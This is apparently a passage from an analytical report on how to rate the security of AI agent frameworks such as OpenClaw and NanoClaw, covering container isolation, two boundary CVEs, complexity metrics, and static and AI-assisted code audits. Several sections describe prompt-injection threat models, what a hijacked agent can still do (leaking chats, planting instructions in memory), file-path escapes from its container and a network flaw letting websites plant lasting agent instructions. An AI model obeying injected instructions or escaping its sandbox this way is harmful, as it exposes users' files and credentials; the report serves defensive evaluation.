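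NanoClaw's skills change the code of the user's own copy. Cohen argues that this is safer because users can review exactly what they are adding, but the benefit depends on whether they do. A new chat adapter becomes part of the host process, outside the containers, so malicious code in it would have more access than the agent. The rater should list the installed skills and find out who read their code.

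### How containers limit damage

NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that an attacker will eventually succeed with prompt injection, which means getting the language model to follow instructions hidden in a message or document. Its designers therefore focus on what a compromised agent could do.

Each active session has its own container, where the agent runs under an unprivileged account. The agent can see its session folder, its group's workspace, some read-only shared code, and any other folders the user has approved. It cannot see the user's home directory or change its own container settings. By default, it can use passwords and keys through the credential proxy but cannot read them.

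The case for isolation does not depend on the amount of code inside the container. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker takes over the agent, and *r* the chance that the boundary then fails. The attacker's chance of reaching the host is *q* × *r*. If *q* is 1, as NanoClaw's designers assume, only *r* matters. Adding 100,000 lines of code to the agent might raise *q*, but it would not change *r* if the connection between container and host stayed the same. OpenClaw's default setup has no container boundary, so the chance of reaching the host is *q*.

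The defaults differ in more ways than whether a container exists:

| | OpenClaw, default | OpenClaw, default sandbox turned on | NanoClaw, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where shell commands run | On the Gateway's machine | In a container | In a container for each session |
| Files within reach | Those of the user account | A separate sandbox workspace | Session folder, group workspace and approved folders |
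| Network access from there | The machine's normal access | None | Open |

NanoClaw can cut its containers off from the internet except through the credential proxy, but this option is off by default because it breaks some tools. So an OpenClaw user who turns on the default sandbox gets a stricter network rule than a NanoClaw user who changes nothing. Cohen also wrote in February that OpenClaw's agents all share one container when the sandbox is on. OpenClaw's current documentation shows how to give each agent its own container, so a rater should check the installation rather than rely on that criticism.

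Even a container that works perfectly leaves the agent with plenty of power. NanoClaw lists what a compromised agent could still do:

- send an attacker's text to any chat it serves, or leak one conversation into another;
- read or destroy everything in its workspace;
- make requests with any credentials its group may use;
- write instructions into its memory that affect later sessions.

Users have to limit this damage by how they divide up the work. For example, an agent that talks to strangers shouldn't share a workspace with one that can publish a company's software. The rater should look at how the user has grouped agents, since the container boundary doesn't separate sessions that share a folder.

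### Two flaws at NanoClaw's boundary

In February, Cohen wrote that an agent could not escape its container, whatever the configuration. Ten weeks later, MITRE's *NanoClaw Host/Container Filesystem Boundary Vulnerability via Outbound Attachment Handling* (2026) described a way for a compromised agent to reach files outside its container. The record, CVE-2026-7875, covers version 1.2.0 and earlier. The flaw was in NanoClaw's host process, not the container software. The host process collects outgoing attachments from the container and later cleans up their folder.

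The host process trusted identifiers and file names from the container and did not check that the files were inside the intended folder. A compromised agent could therefore make the host read files outside that folder and, in some cases, delete other folders.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-56692, was in the code that forwards attached files. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026), the host checked that a file's name was safe but not whether the file was a link to something elsewhere on the machine. A compromised agent could use this to obtain files the host could read. NanoClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.1.17.

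The two flaws differ in severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-7875 scores 8.8 under version 3, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the later flaw 5.5. Under the newer version 4, the scores are 9.3 and 6.8. The first flaw scores higher mainly because it could damage or delete data as well as reveal it.

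Both scores are for attacks that require some existing access to the system. In an agent, a successful prompt injection can provide that access, and NanoClaw's designers expect one to succeed eventually. The requirement is therefore less reassuring than it would be for most software, and a rater should be slow to discount a flaw at an agent's boundary just because it is scored as "local".

The flaws also repeat the pattern in OpenClaw's adapters on a smaller scale. Two pieces of NanoClaw's host code handled files from a container, and each had its own incomplete check. For files going the other way, from the host into a container, NanoClaw's documentation now describes one shared guard. It checks that the folders are real and not links, and refuses any path that ends outside the session's folder.

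A small system can still fail badly if the flaw is in one of its few critical checks. NanoClaw had far less code than OpenClaw, but its protection of the host depended on a few file-handling functions, and two of them were wrong. Small size still helps, because a reviewer can list everything that crosses the boundary and read all the code that handles it. For NanoClaw, the list is incoming and outgoing files, cleanup, approved folders, credentials and approvals.

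Stronger isolation would not necessarily have prevented these flaws. Docker (2026) offers virtual machines that separate NanoClaw's agents from the host more thoroughly than ordinary containers do. But if a process outside the virtual machine still opens whatever files the agent supplies, the agent can exploit a bug in that process without escaping the virtual machine.

### The trusted code inside an isolation layer

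Every isolation layer adds code that has to work correctly. OpenClaw's optional sandbox originally passed its container settings to Docker without checking them, so unsafe settings could give the agent access to the host. Suwansathit and colleagues report that the fix added 691 lines and removed six. Nearly all the new code is security code, and a mistake in it could reintroduce the vulnerability.

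An outside layer can bring flaws of a different kind. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with fixed limits on which files the agent may change (NVIDIA, *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH*, 2026). In August, Waqas (2026) reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a mistake in NemoClaw's network configuration allowed malicious websites to reach a model server on the user's machine and plant lasting instructions for the agent. The file limits did not stop this attack, because it came through the network and changed what the model was told.

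AgentKernel takes isolation much further. It treats the agent and its model as untrusted and puts a security layer between them and everything they use. All requests to models, tools and storage must pass through three adapters. The layer checks the agent's identity, labels incoming text by origin, tracks which memories came from untrusted sources, and limits what each tool can do on the machine.

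Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted code in this design is large and that they have not minimized it. It includes a central identity registry, the security layer, the three adapters, cryptographic code, and checks that run inside the Linux kernel. It also includes language models that judge whether text or actions are safe. Nobody has yet measured how well those models resist attacks in this role.

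Elsewhere in the paper, a list of the trusted parts omits the language models, even though a wrong judgement by one of them could let a harmful instruction through. A rater should test each component against the definition of trusted code instead of copying the project's list.

The protection also depends on the three adapters being the only way out. If a user leaves an old password where the agent can read it, or gives the agent direct access to a disk, the agent can bypass the layer. Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever installs the system to prevent this, so the rater would have to check each installation.

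Adding a layer of trusted code can still improve security. With NanoClaw's containers, for example, protecting the host's files does not depend on trusting the large agent program. The gain is smaller if the new layer is large or if the old code remains trusted for other reasons. The rater should list the trusted code for each security rule with and without the layer, and compare the two lists.

Zou and colleagues suggest a way to shorten such a list when they ask whether AgentKernel could drop the language model that approves actions if its fixed rules and kernel checks were precise enough to do the job alone. Similarly, a rater can ask the developers of any isolation layer which security rule would fail if each component were removed.

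## Whether complexity measures predict vulnerabilities

A complexity score is useful for security only if code with higher scores tends to contain more vulnerabilities. Researchers have tested this since at least 2008, mostly on large programs such as browsers and operating systems. They have generally found that vulnerable code is more complex on average. But complexity scores are poor at identifying which files are vulnerable, and a line count often works about as well.

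### Predicting flaws in Firefox and Windows

In most of these studies, researchers take a well-known program, mark the files that developers later changed to fix a vulnerability, and measure the complexity of every file. They then build a model that flags files as probably vulnerable. Precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable files that the model flags.

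Shin and Williams (2008) compared nine complexity measures with recorded security problems in the JavaScript engine of Mozilla, the project behind Firefox. The strongest correlation was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They suggested that security might need new measures for the kind of complexity that leads to security problems. A second 2008 paper by Shin and Williams used nine measures to predict which code was vulnerable. The predictions raised few false alarms but missed many vulnerabilities.

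In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (2010), Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams studied Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. They counted a binary, or compiled program file, as vulnerable if Microsoft changed it in a security update after release. The number of vulnerabilities in a binary correlated at 0.276 with its total cyclomatic complexity, 0.281 with its lines of code, and 0.292 with how often engineers had edited it.

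They then trained models on two-thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Median precision was highest, at 67%, for models that used code changes, dependencies or the structure of the engineering teams. The best median recall was about 20%, even with every measure combined, so a team that reviewed only the flagged binaries would have missed about four out of five vulnerable ones.

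In 2011, Shin and three colleagues published a model that combined complexity with code changes and developer activity. *Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model found more than 80% of the known vulnerable files in both Firefox and the Red Hat Linux kernel, and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the other files. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (Yu, Theisen and colleagues, 2018) gives a less favourable account of Shin's results, in which 83% of the vulnerable files were found but as few as 5% of the flagged files were vulnerable.

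Both descriptions can be right because vulnerable files are rare. In Yu and colleagues' data, 271 of 28,750 Firefox files were vulnerable. A model with 80% recall would find 217 of them. If it also flagged 25% of the other 28,479 files, it would raise about 7,120 false alarms, and its precision would be 3%. Reviewers would find about three times as many vulnerable files as they would by reading the same number at random, but they would have to read more than 7,000 files, about a quarter of Firefox.

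Chowdhury and Zulkernine measured complexity, coupling and cohesion (how closely the contents of a module belong together) in 52 releases of Firefox. Wei and colleagues report that the two researchers concluded the three kinds of measure were effective in combination. But Yu and colleagues put the recall of the study's predictors at just 23%.

In 2014, Walden and colleagues compared measures of this kind with text mining, which looks for words that often appear in the source code of vulnerable files. Yu and colleagues report that text mining had better precision and recall, and they saw the same pattern in their own Firefox tests. Walden and colleagues also used a model trained on one project to predict vulnerabilities in another, with poor results. In one case, reviewers would have had to read 49% of the files to find 66% of the vulnerabilities. This is a serious problem for a new agent,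 which has no history for training a model.

Some later studies report much better results, but a rater should check what share of the test files were vulnerable. Wei and colleagues used line counts, cyclomatic complexity and coupling to predict vulnerable classes in Firefox 43. Their best model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 90%. However, they tested it on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable classes, while only 616 of the 6,835 classes in Firefox were vulnerable. With the same error rates on the whole program, the model would find about 556 vulnerable classes and raise about 571 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 49%.

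False alarms have also limited the use of these models in practice. Munaiah and Meneely (2019), in *Systematization of Vulnerability Discovery Knowledge*, add that developers often can't work out from the measures what to do. A developer who learns that a file has a high score doesn't know what might be wrong with it.

### Separating complexity from size

Longer files tend to have more branches and more flaws. Complexity can therefore seem to predict vulnerabilities when it is only standing in for size. This invented program has 2,000 files, divided by length and by complexity:

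| | Less complex files | More complex files |
|---|---|---|
| Short files | 8 of 800 vulnerable (1%) | 2 of 200 vulnerable (1%) |
| Long files | 20 of 200 vulnerable (10%) | 80 of 800 vulnerable (10%) |
| All files | 28 of 1,000 vulnerable (2.8%) | 82 of 1,000 vulnerable (8.2%) |

Overall, the more complex files are almost three times as likely to be vulnerable, but only because most of them are long. Among files of similar length, complexity makes no difference, so a complexity score adds nothing to a risk rating that already accounts for length.

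If complexity predicted vulnerabilities independently of file length, the percentages would also differ within a row. For example, 5% of the less complex long files might be vulnerable, compared with 11% of the more complex ones.

Measured complexity overlaps heavily with code size. *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study* (Tashtoush, Al-Maolegi and Arkok, 2014) examined 505 modules of software for a NASA science instrument. Cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of 0.85 with lines of code, so it was mostly measuring length, and its correlation with the number of errors was only 0.059. However, these were ordinary errors rather than vulnerabilities, and most modules had none, which makes a high correlation hard to get.

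The Vista study can't show whether cyclomatic complexity helps predict vulnerabilities beyond what line count already predicts. The two measures have almost identical correlations with vulnerabilities, and the study groups them together in its prediction models. To separate their effects, a researcher has to compare files of similar length or use a statistical model that includes both measures.

### What happened when two teams cut down OpenSSL

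Some of the best evidence that less code means fewer flaws comes from the encryption library OpenSSL. In April 2014, its developers announced and fixed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the private memory of web servers. The OpenBSD project then made a smaller version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL, that dropped 22% of the code, and Google made one called BoringSSL that dropped 70%.

Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, identified 59 vulnerabilities that were already in OpenSSL when the teams copied it but that came to light only after both new versions were out. They checked by hand which of these flaws remained in each version:

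| | Code removed | Vulnerabilities removed | Vulnerabilities left |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 15 of 59 (25%) | 44 |
| BoringSSL | 70% | 24 of 59 (41%) | 35 |

Since both versions started from the same code, differences in what the programs do or who first wrote them can't explain the result. The comparison covers only flaws inherited from that code, though, not any that the two teams added.

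Blessing and colleagues describe the relationship as linear, but BoringSSL's figures don't fit that well. The 30% of the code that Google kept contained 59% of the vulnerabilities, so the number of known vulnerabilities per line roughly doubled even as the total fell. A rating based on vulnerabilities per line would have worsened. One possible reason is that researchers had examined the outdated features Google removed less closely than the rest of the code.

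Blessing and colleagues also found that four major OpenSSL releases from 2005 to 2015 introduced about one vulnerability for every thousand lines they added, with a range of 0.77 to 1.76. They report a strong correlation of 0.8 between the lines added in each release and the vulnerabilities introduced, but the correlation calculated from their table is 0.4. Either figure would be weak evidence, because with only four releases, rankings by lines added and by vulnerabilities would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

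These results are about size. Average cyclomatic complexity barely varied across the four releases, from 6.7 to 6.9, so they can't show whether intricate code is worse than simple code of the same length. A comparison of four different systems gives a hint that it might be:

| System | Average cyclomatic complexity | Vulnerabilities per thousand lines added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6.5 | 1.19 |
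| NSS, Mozilla's encryption library | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Ubuntu Linux | 4.3 | 0.40 |
| Wireshark, a network analysis tool | 2.9 | 0.29 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, and dividing by lines of code removes much of the effect of size. But four systems is again a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. For instance, researchers examined OpenSSL unusually closely after Heartbleed.

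### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often holds money. *Assessing Vulnerability in Smart Contracts* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, 2024) measured 21 properties of 16,239 contracts, including length, nesting, coupling and cyclomatic complexity. Only 258 of the contracts, or 1.6%, were vulnerable.

The study's two main results seem to conflict. No measure had a correlation with vulnerability above 0.18, which is weak by the study's standards. Yet for most measures, the difference between vulnerable and safe contracts was large by the study's standards, based on Cliff's delta. This statistic is the chance that a random vulnerable contract scores higher than a random safe one, minus the chance that it scores lower. It was 0.71 for line count.

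The conflict disappears once the rarity of vulnerable contracts is taken into account. When a measure has few tied values, the correlation is approximately:

ρ = δ × √(3*p*(1 − *p*))

Here ρ is the correlation, δ is Cliff's delta, and *p* is the share of contracts that are vulnerable. With *p* at 1.6%, the square root is about 0.22, so even a measure that perfectly separated vulnerable contracts from the rest would have a correlation of only 0.22. Line count has a δ of 0.71, and 0.71 × 0.22 is about 0.15, the correlation the study reports. The rarity of vulnerabilities probably also lowered the correlations for Windows Vista.

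Cliff's delta is the more useful figure here. It implies that if a rater picked one vulnerable and one safe contract at random, the vulnerable one would be longer about 85% of the time. It would have the higher average cyclomatic complexity about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Length was therefore again the better indicator. Several other measures, such as the number of statements and total cyclomatic complexity, were so closely related to length that the study describes them as potentially redundant.

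The dataset's labelling may exaggerate the effect of length. Its creators searched for code patterns typical of eight kinds of vulnerability and then checked the matches by hand, and a longer contract has more chances to match a pattern. Jamshidiyan Tehrani also points out that a complex contract may simply be doing a harder job. The same is true of agents, since supporting 15 messaging services is a harder job than supporting two.

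### Vulnerabilities in AI-written patches

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) tested whether AI models, which write much of the code in today's agents, introduce more vulnerabilities when they work on complex projects. They used tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. They ran three security scanners on each AI-written patch, kept the files that at least two scanners flagged, and checked those findings by hand. Across about 21,000 tasks, the model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the human developers' patches for the same tasks.

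The number of vulnerabilities that Llama introduced had no clear correlation with the complexity of the project. The correlation was 0.14 with the number of Python files and −0.06 with average cyclomatic complexity, and neither was statistically significant.

However, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. With only 49 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, which is roughly as high as the correlations in the Vista study. Sajadi and colleagues also gave Llama the exact files that needed changing, so it never had to navigate a large codebase. They tested four coding agents as well, but on only 12 projects. Three of those agents introduced only nine vulnerabilities in total, and most of the fourth agent's 44 came from three tasks.

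The number of files a patch changed was a better warning sign than the complexity of the project. Llama's vulnerable patches changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. For the agent OpenHands, the averages were 344 for vulnerable patches and 11 for all patches. Part of this difference may come from the method, because scanners have more chances to flag something in a patch that changes more files. The length and complexity of the generated code were not similar warning signs. Llama's vulnerable patches had fewer lines than its average patch and about the same cyclomatic complexity.

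For a fast-changing project such as OpenClaw, a rater could therefore record how many files a typical change touches. This number is easy to get from the project's change history and may be a better indicator of the risk of new flaws than the complexity of the whole codebase.

### Why advisories per line can't rank OpenClaw and NanoClaw

The studies of Firefox, Windows and OpenSSL count only vulnerabilities that somebody found and published. People look harder for vulnerabilities in popular software, so it gets more advisories even if its code is no worse.

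Two smaller forks of OpenSSL, LibreSSL and BoringSSL, show how large this bias can be. From 2010 to 2020, the main US vulnerability database listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. But Blessing and colleagues read the code and project records and found that at least 44 known OpenSSL flaws had also affected LibreSSL and 35 had affected BoringSSL. The database therefore undercounted vulnerabilities by a factor of at least seven for LibreSSL and 35 for BoringSSL.

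The same problem affects any comparison of OpenClaw and NanoClaw. The obvious calculation divides each agent's published flaws by its lines of code:

| | OpenClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 470 advisories, to 15 April 2026 | Two CVEs, covered earlier |
| Runtime lines, from NanoClaw's website | 434,453 | About 29,300 |
| Published flaws per thousand lines | 1.08 | 0.07 |

OpenClaw's rate is about 16 times higher. If the rater instead uses the 535 reports that OpenClaw's maintainers had published by 30 April, the rate rises to 1.23. Two more weeks of searching can raise the rate even if the code stays the same.

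Unequal searching and reporting can easily produce a 16-fold difference. If researchers had found half of OpenClaw's flaws but only 3% of NanoClaw's, both agents would have about 2.2 flaws per thousand lines. Nobody knows the real percentages, so we can't tell from the published rates which agent has the better code.

NanoClaw's rate also depends heavily on which line count the rater uses. The website's figure is from late 2026, but the first of the two flaws affected version 1.2.0 and earlier, when the program was probably much smaller. With the March count of about 3,900 lines, NanoClaw's rate would be 0.51, and OpenClaw's would be only about twice as high. Because NanoClaw has only two known flaws, one new CVE would raise its rate by half.

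The wider boundary counts Claude Code as part of NanoClaw, so a rater who uses it must include Claude Code's vulnerabilities as well as its lines. Dividing the two CVEs by the larger line count would lower the rate to 0.004, but it would leave those vulnerabilities out.

Advisory counts can also depend on how the code is organized. The identity mistake in OpenClaw's chat adapters accounts for 13 advisories, but the same mistake in one shared function might have produced only one.

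Comparisons within a single project are more reliable because its parts share the same users, maintainers and reporting rules. A rater could take OpenClaw's Gateway, channels and command policy and divide the number of advisories for each by its lines of code. Researchers still search some parts more than others, but the difference is probably smaller than between a famous agent and a little-known one.

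### What carries over to agents

Agent software has a short security record. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collected published flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to tools such as databases and file systems. It started with 119 records up to February 2026 and kept 24 after removing duplicates, incomplete entries and flaws in unrelated products that share the abbreviation.

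It would be hard to learn much about complexity from 24 flaws. Suppose each was in a different project, and 14 of those projects were more complex than the typical MCP project. If complexity had no effect, chance alone would produce 14 or more such projects 27% of the time. At least 17 of the 24 would have to be more complex before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real sample is weaker because three of the flaws were in the same program, Anthropic's server for the version-control tool Git. The dataset also contains only vulnerable software, so a researcher would have to add projects without known flaws for comparison.

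Scanning projects directly gives a larger sample and avoids the bias towards famous ones. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used automated scanners on 222 open-source MCP servers, which provide tools to agents, and found at least one weakness in 191 (86%). It scored each server by the types of weakness found and how often each occurred, not by the complexity of its code. Someone could add line counts and cyclomatic complexity to these results, but scanner warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and longer programs will usually trigger more warnings.

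The link between code size and the number of flaws probably applies to agents too. It appears in encryption libraries, Windows and smart contracts, and the basic reason is that more code gives developers more chances to make mistakes, whatever the language. OpenSSL's rate of one vulnerability per thousand lines is much less likely to apply. Blessing and colleagues classified 37% of the flaws in encryption libraries as memory errors, most of which can't happen in a language like TypeScript, which manages memory automatically. OpenClaw's advisories more often involve missing or inconsistent permission checks.

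A rater shouldn't reuse a prediction model or cut-off score from studies of Firefox or Windows, because predictions carry over poorly even between conventional programs. These studies also didn't cover the features that make agents unusual, such as a language model that chooses the next step or prompts that act like program logic.

There is some evidence that exposure to outsiders predicts vulnerabilities better than complexity does. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) used crash reports from Windows 8 to estimate which code was reachable by outside data. The method selected 48.4% of the binaries, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Yu and colleagues report that a similar approach in Firefox selected 15.8% of the source files, which contained 73.6% of the vulnerabilities. These figures may overstate how well the method works, since researchers often find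 vulnerabilities by making programs crash. Even so, the results are a reason to count an agent's routes from untrusted input to privileged actions as well as the branches in its code.

OpenClaw now has enough security fixes to test directly whether complexity predicts vulnerabilities. A researcher could match each file changed in those fixes with an unchanged file of similar length from the same part of the program, then compare their cyclomatic complexity just before the fix. If the fixed files were consistently more complex, cyclomatic complexity would give a rater information about risk that line count does not.

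## Testing how hard the code is to audit

A rater can directly measure how well reviewers and tools find flaws in the code by auditing it and recording what they find, miss and fail to finish. Past vulnerabilities can show whether complex code tends to have more flaws, but not how well anyone can find them. Because the audit results are measured separately from line counts and complexity scores, the rater can check whether the scores agree with them.

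### How to run a trial audit

A trial audit tests people and tools on flaws that the rater already knows about, then on the current code:

1. Choose past flaws from the project's advisories, and retrieve the source code from just before each fix. Use flaws published after the tools' developers wrote their rules. For a language model, use flaws published after its training data ends, since it may otherwise remember the answers.
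2. Run each tool on the vulnerable code with a time limit. Record which flaws it reports and which checks don't finish.
3. Run the tool again on the fixed code. If the same warning appears, the tool was probably reacting to something else.
4. Give some of the vulnerable code to human reviewers, also with a time limit, without telling them what is wrong.
5. Run the tools on the whole current codebase. Count the findings, check a random sample by hand, and record how long each check takes.

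The first four steps estimate an auditor's recall. The last step estimates its precision and how much work its findings create.

NanoClaw has too few published flaws for the first step. A rater could instead plant flaws in a private copy, for example by deleting the check that keeps an attachment inside its folder. This is a weaker test because planted flaws may be simpler than the ones developers make by accident.

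### ClawAudit's results on OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues did much of this for OpenClaw in June 2026 with ClawAudit, a set of rules they wrote for two static analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep searches source code for patterns. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, so it can follow some connections between functions.

The researchers started with all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript. Of the remaining 446, they used the 229 published before 1 April to write their rules, then tested the rules once on the 217 published later.

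The rules look for operations that lack a safeguard. For example, one CodeQL query reports code that builds a file path from a variable with a name like "input" or "filename" without checking, in the same function, that the path stays inside a permitted folder.

| Tool | Later flaws found with standard rules | Later flaws found with ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
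| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Running both tools with their standard rules would have found 68 of the 217 flaws, or 31.3%. The standard and new rules differed most on flaws in which a program follows a link to a file it should not open, like one of the two flaws at NanoClaw's boundary. Across both periods, Semgrep's standard rules found none of these 15 flaws and CodeQL's found three. With the new rules, each tool found 13.

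The new rules did about as well on the later advisories as on the ones they came from. Semgrep's recall rose from 65.5% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's fell from 79.0% to 75.1%. If the rules had only matched details specific to the earlier flaws, recall would have dropped much more.

However, the scoring was generous. A tool got credit for finding a flaw if it flagged anything in a file that developers later changed to fix that flaw, even something unrelated. Broad rules that produce many warnings will get some of this credit by luck. Zhang and colleagues did not run the rules on the fixed files or on comparable harmless files, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was luck. Step 3 of the trial audit would help answer that.

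### The hours behind 3,473 findings

On the full OpenClaw repository, Semgrep with the added rules produced 3,473 findings outside test files, and CodeQL produced 3,756. The researchers checked 25 findings from each tool and found that three from each were real, a precision of 12%.

Suppose checking a finding takes 15 minutes. That figure is an assumption, since the study gives no times. The Semgrep findings would take:

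3,473 × 15 minutes = 52,095 minutes, or about 868 hours

That is nearly 22 weeks of full-time work for one reviewer. At 12% precision, the reviewer would find about 417 real problems, or one for every two hours and five minutes of checking.

But 25 findings is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true precision runs from about 2.5% to 31%. The 3,473 findings could therefore include fewer than 90 real problems or more than 1,000, and finding each one could take anywhere from 48 minutes to almost ten hours on average. To estimate precision to within about five percentage points, the researchers would have had to check around 160 findings, which would have taken 40 hours at the same speed.

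These numbers probably overstate how many flaws are exploitable, for two reasons. First, the single reviewer counted a finding as real if the code matched the pattern the rule described, whether or not an attacker could use it. Second, Zhang and colleagues spread the sample across rules. All six real findings came from narrow rules, while the broad rules that produced the most findings had no real ones in the sample. If narrow rules were overrepresented in the sample, precision across all the findings is lower than 12%.

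Given that pattern, a team with limited time could start with the results from the narrow rules and review those from the broad rules after another tool has filtered them.

### What size caused and what unfamiliar code caused

OpenClaw's size can't explain the low recall with standard rules, because for each past flaw the tools scanned only the files that the fix later changed, not the whole repository. Together, those files came to less than 30 kilobytes on average, or roughly 1,000 lines of code at most.

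A better explanation is that the standard rules target conventional web applications, where untrusted data arrives in a web request and ends up in a database query or a web page. In an agent, untrusted data may arrive in a model's reply and end up in a shell command or a stored memory. Adding rules for agent code tripled Semgrep's recall on the same small files.

The small files may also have put CodeQL at a disadvantage. Many of its standard queries trace data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, and they can't do this if the entry point is in a file the researchers left out. CodeQL might therefore have found some of the missed flaws if it had scanned the full repository.

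Size probably did matter when Zhang and colleagues ran CodeQL on all 16,433 files. On a 64-core machine, 21 of its 104 standard queries failed to finish within four hours each. These included the queries for command injection and server-side request forgery, which together account for 50 of the 446 advisories. On the small sets of files, every CodeQL run had finished within an hour.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that an agent's code also has more and longer routes between untrusted data and sensitive operations than these queries were built to handle. Separating the two causes would require running the same queries on a web application as large as OpenClaw. A rater can get part of the answer with less work by running the queries on successively larger portions of OpenClaw and noting the size at which they no longer finish. ClawAudit's own queries, many of which check only within one function,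 all finished in seconds or minutes.

The amount of checking also depends on the size of the codebase. If NanoClaw produced Semgrep findings at the same rate per line as OpenClaw, its 29,300 lines would give about 234 findings. One person could check those in about 59 hours, or a week and a half, compared with 868 hours for OpenClaw. This is only a projection, because Zhang and colleagues did not test NanoClaw, and the precision might be just as bad as OpenClaw's.

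Some flaws are hard for these tools to find regardless of the code's size or kind. Even with the new rules, Semgrep found only 37.5% of the flaws where a list of forbidden items was incomplete, and CodeQL found 50%. The code that reads such a list can be correct, so an auditor can spot a missing item only by knowing what the developers meant to forbid.

### How long a careful human review takes

A person who reads code for security flaws covers a few hundred lines an hour at most. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, suggests 250 lines an hour as a baseline for planning in *Code review Metrics* and gives an average of 100 to 200 in *Automated Code Review*. When planning its reviews, a security team at the telephone company Qwest assumed about 180 lines an hour, not counting comments, and added about the same amount of time for preparation (Wall, 2010, *code review engagement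 scoping*).

| Review speed | 30,000 lines (about NanoClaw's size) | 430,000 lines (about OpenClaw's size) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 lines an hour | 120 hours | 1,720 hours |
| 200 lines an hour | 150 hours | 2,150 hours |
| 100 lines an hour | 300 hours | 4,300 hours |
| 180 lines an hour, plus equal preparation | 333 hours | 4,778 hours |

One full-time reviewer would need three to eight weeks to review NanoClaw, and ten months to almost two and a half years to review OpenClaw. Even the 3,000-line February version of NanoClaw would have taken 12 to 33 hours, though Cohen thought a developer could review it in an afternoon.

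These speeds come from practitioners' experience rather than controlled experiments, and all predate AI assistants. Using them also assumes that every line is equally hard to review, so the ratio between the two agents is the same in each row. The real gap is probably wider, because a larger program has more interactions to review. OpenClaw would also change a great deal during a year-long review.

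In a trial audit, a rater should record both how long the reviewers took and how many of the known flaws they found, because speed alone doesn't measure quality. OWASP notes that reviewers normally find more defects per hour when they read more slowly.

### Language models as auditors

Until recently, language models were not obviously better at this than a line counter. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested models on a collection of about 225,000 functions written in C and C++, of which 6,062 had vulnerabilities. They compared the models with a simple classifier that saw only 23 measurements of each function, such as its cyclomatic complexity and number of loops. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

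| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best language model tested | 20.69 |
| Classifier using 23 code metrics | 20.32 |
| GPT-4o | 5.31 |
| Random guessing | 4.42 |

A classifier that used only one metric reached more than 90% of UniXcoder's performance. When the researchers changed a function's metrics, the models' predictions tended to shift by a similar amount, which suggests the models were mostly reacting to surface features like length.

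This finding applies to the models of that time and how people used them. UniXcoder is tiny by current standards, and the models evaluated each function separately. Auditing systems in 2026 can search a whole repository, trace a request across files, and test suspected vulnerabilities.

GitHub's Security Lab built one such system. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, it works in three stages. First, a model divides the program into components and notes what each is for and where untrusted input enters. It then suggests kinds of flaws each component might have. Finally, with a fresh context, it checks every suggestion against the source code and must supply file names, line numbers and a realistic attack.

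The system flagged 1,003 possible issues in more than 40 repositories, mostly web applications, and classified 139 as vulnerabilities. After removing duplicates, the team checked the remaining 91 by hand. They rejected 20 (22%) as false, set aside 52 (57%) as too minor, and kept 19 (21%) that were serious enough to report.

In ClawAudit's sample, 88% of the findings were false, although the two studies defined a real finding differently. Their workloads differ even more. At 15 minutes each, GitHub's 91 findings from more than 40 projects would take 23 hours to check, compared with 868 hours for the Semgrep findings from OpenClaw alone. The GitHub estimate is probably low, since the team tried to reproduce each attack.

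The system did well on flaws in business logic, which pattern-matching tools struggle with. It confirmed six of the 24 it had suggested, the highest rate of any named category. In the chat program Rocket.Chat, it found that one version of the login code started the password check but didn't wait for the result. The program treated the unfinished check as a success, so anyone could log in to an account with any password.

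In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli says that language models are especially good at spotting inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing in one place but present in similar ones. OpenClaw's chat adapters had many such flaws, so an AI auditor might do better on OpenClaw than ClawAudit's rules did.

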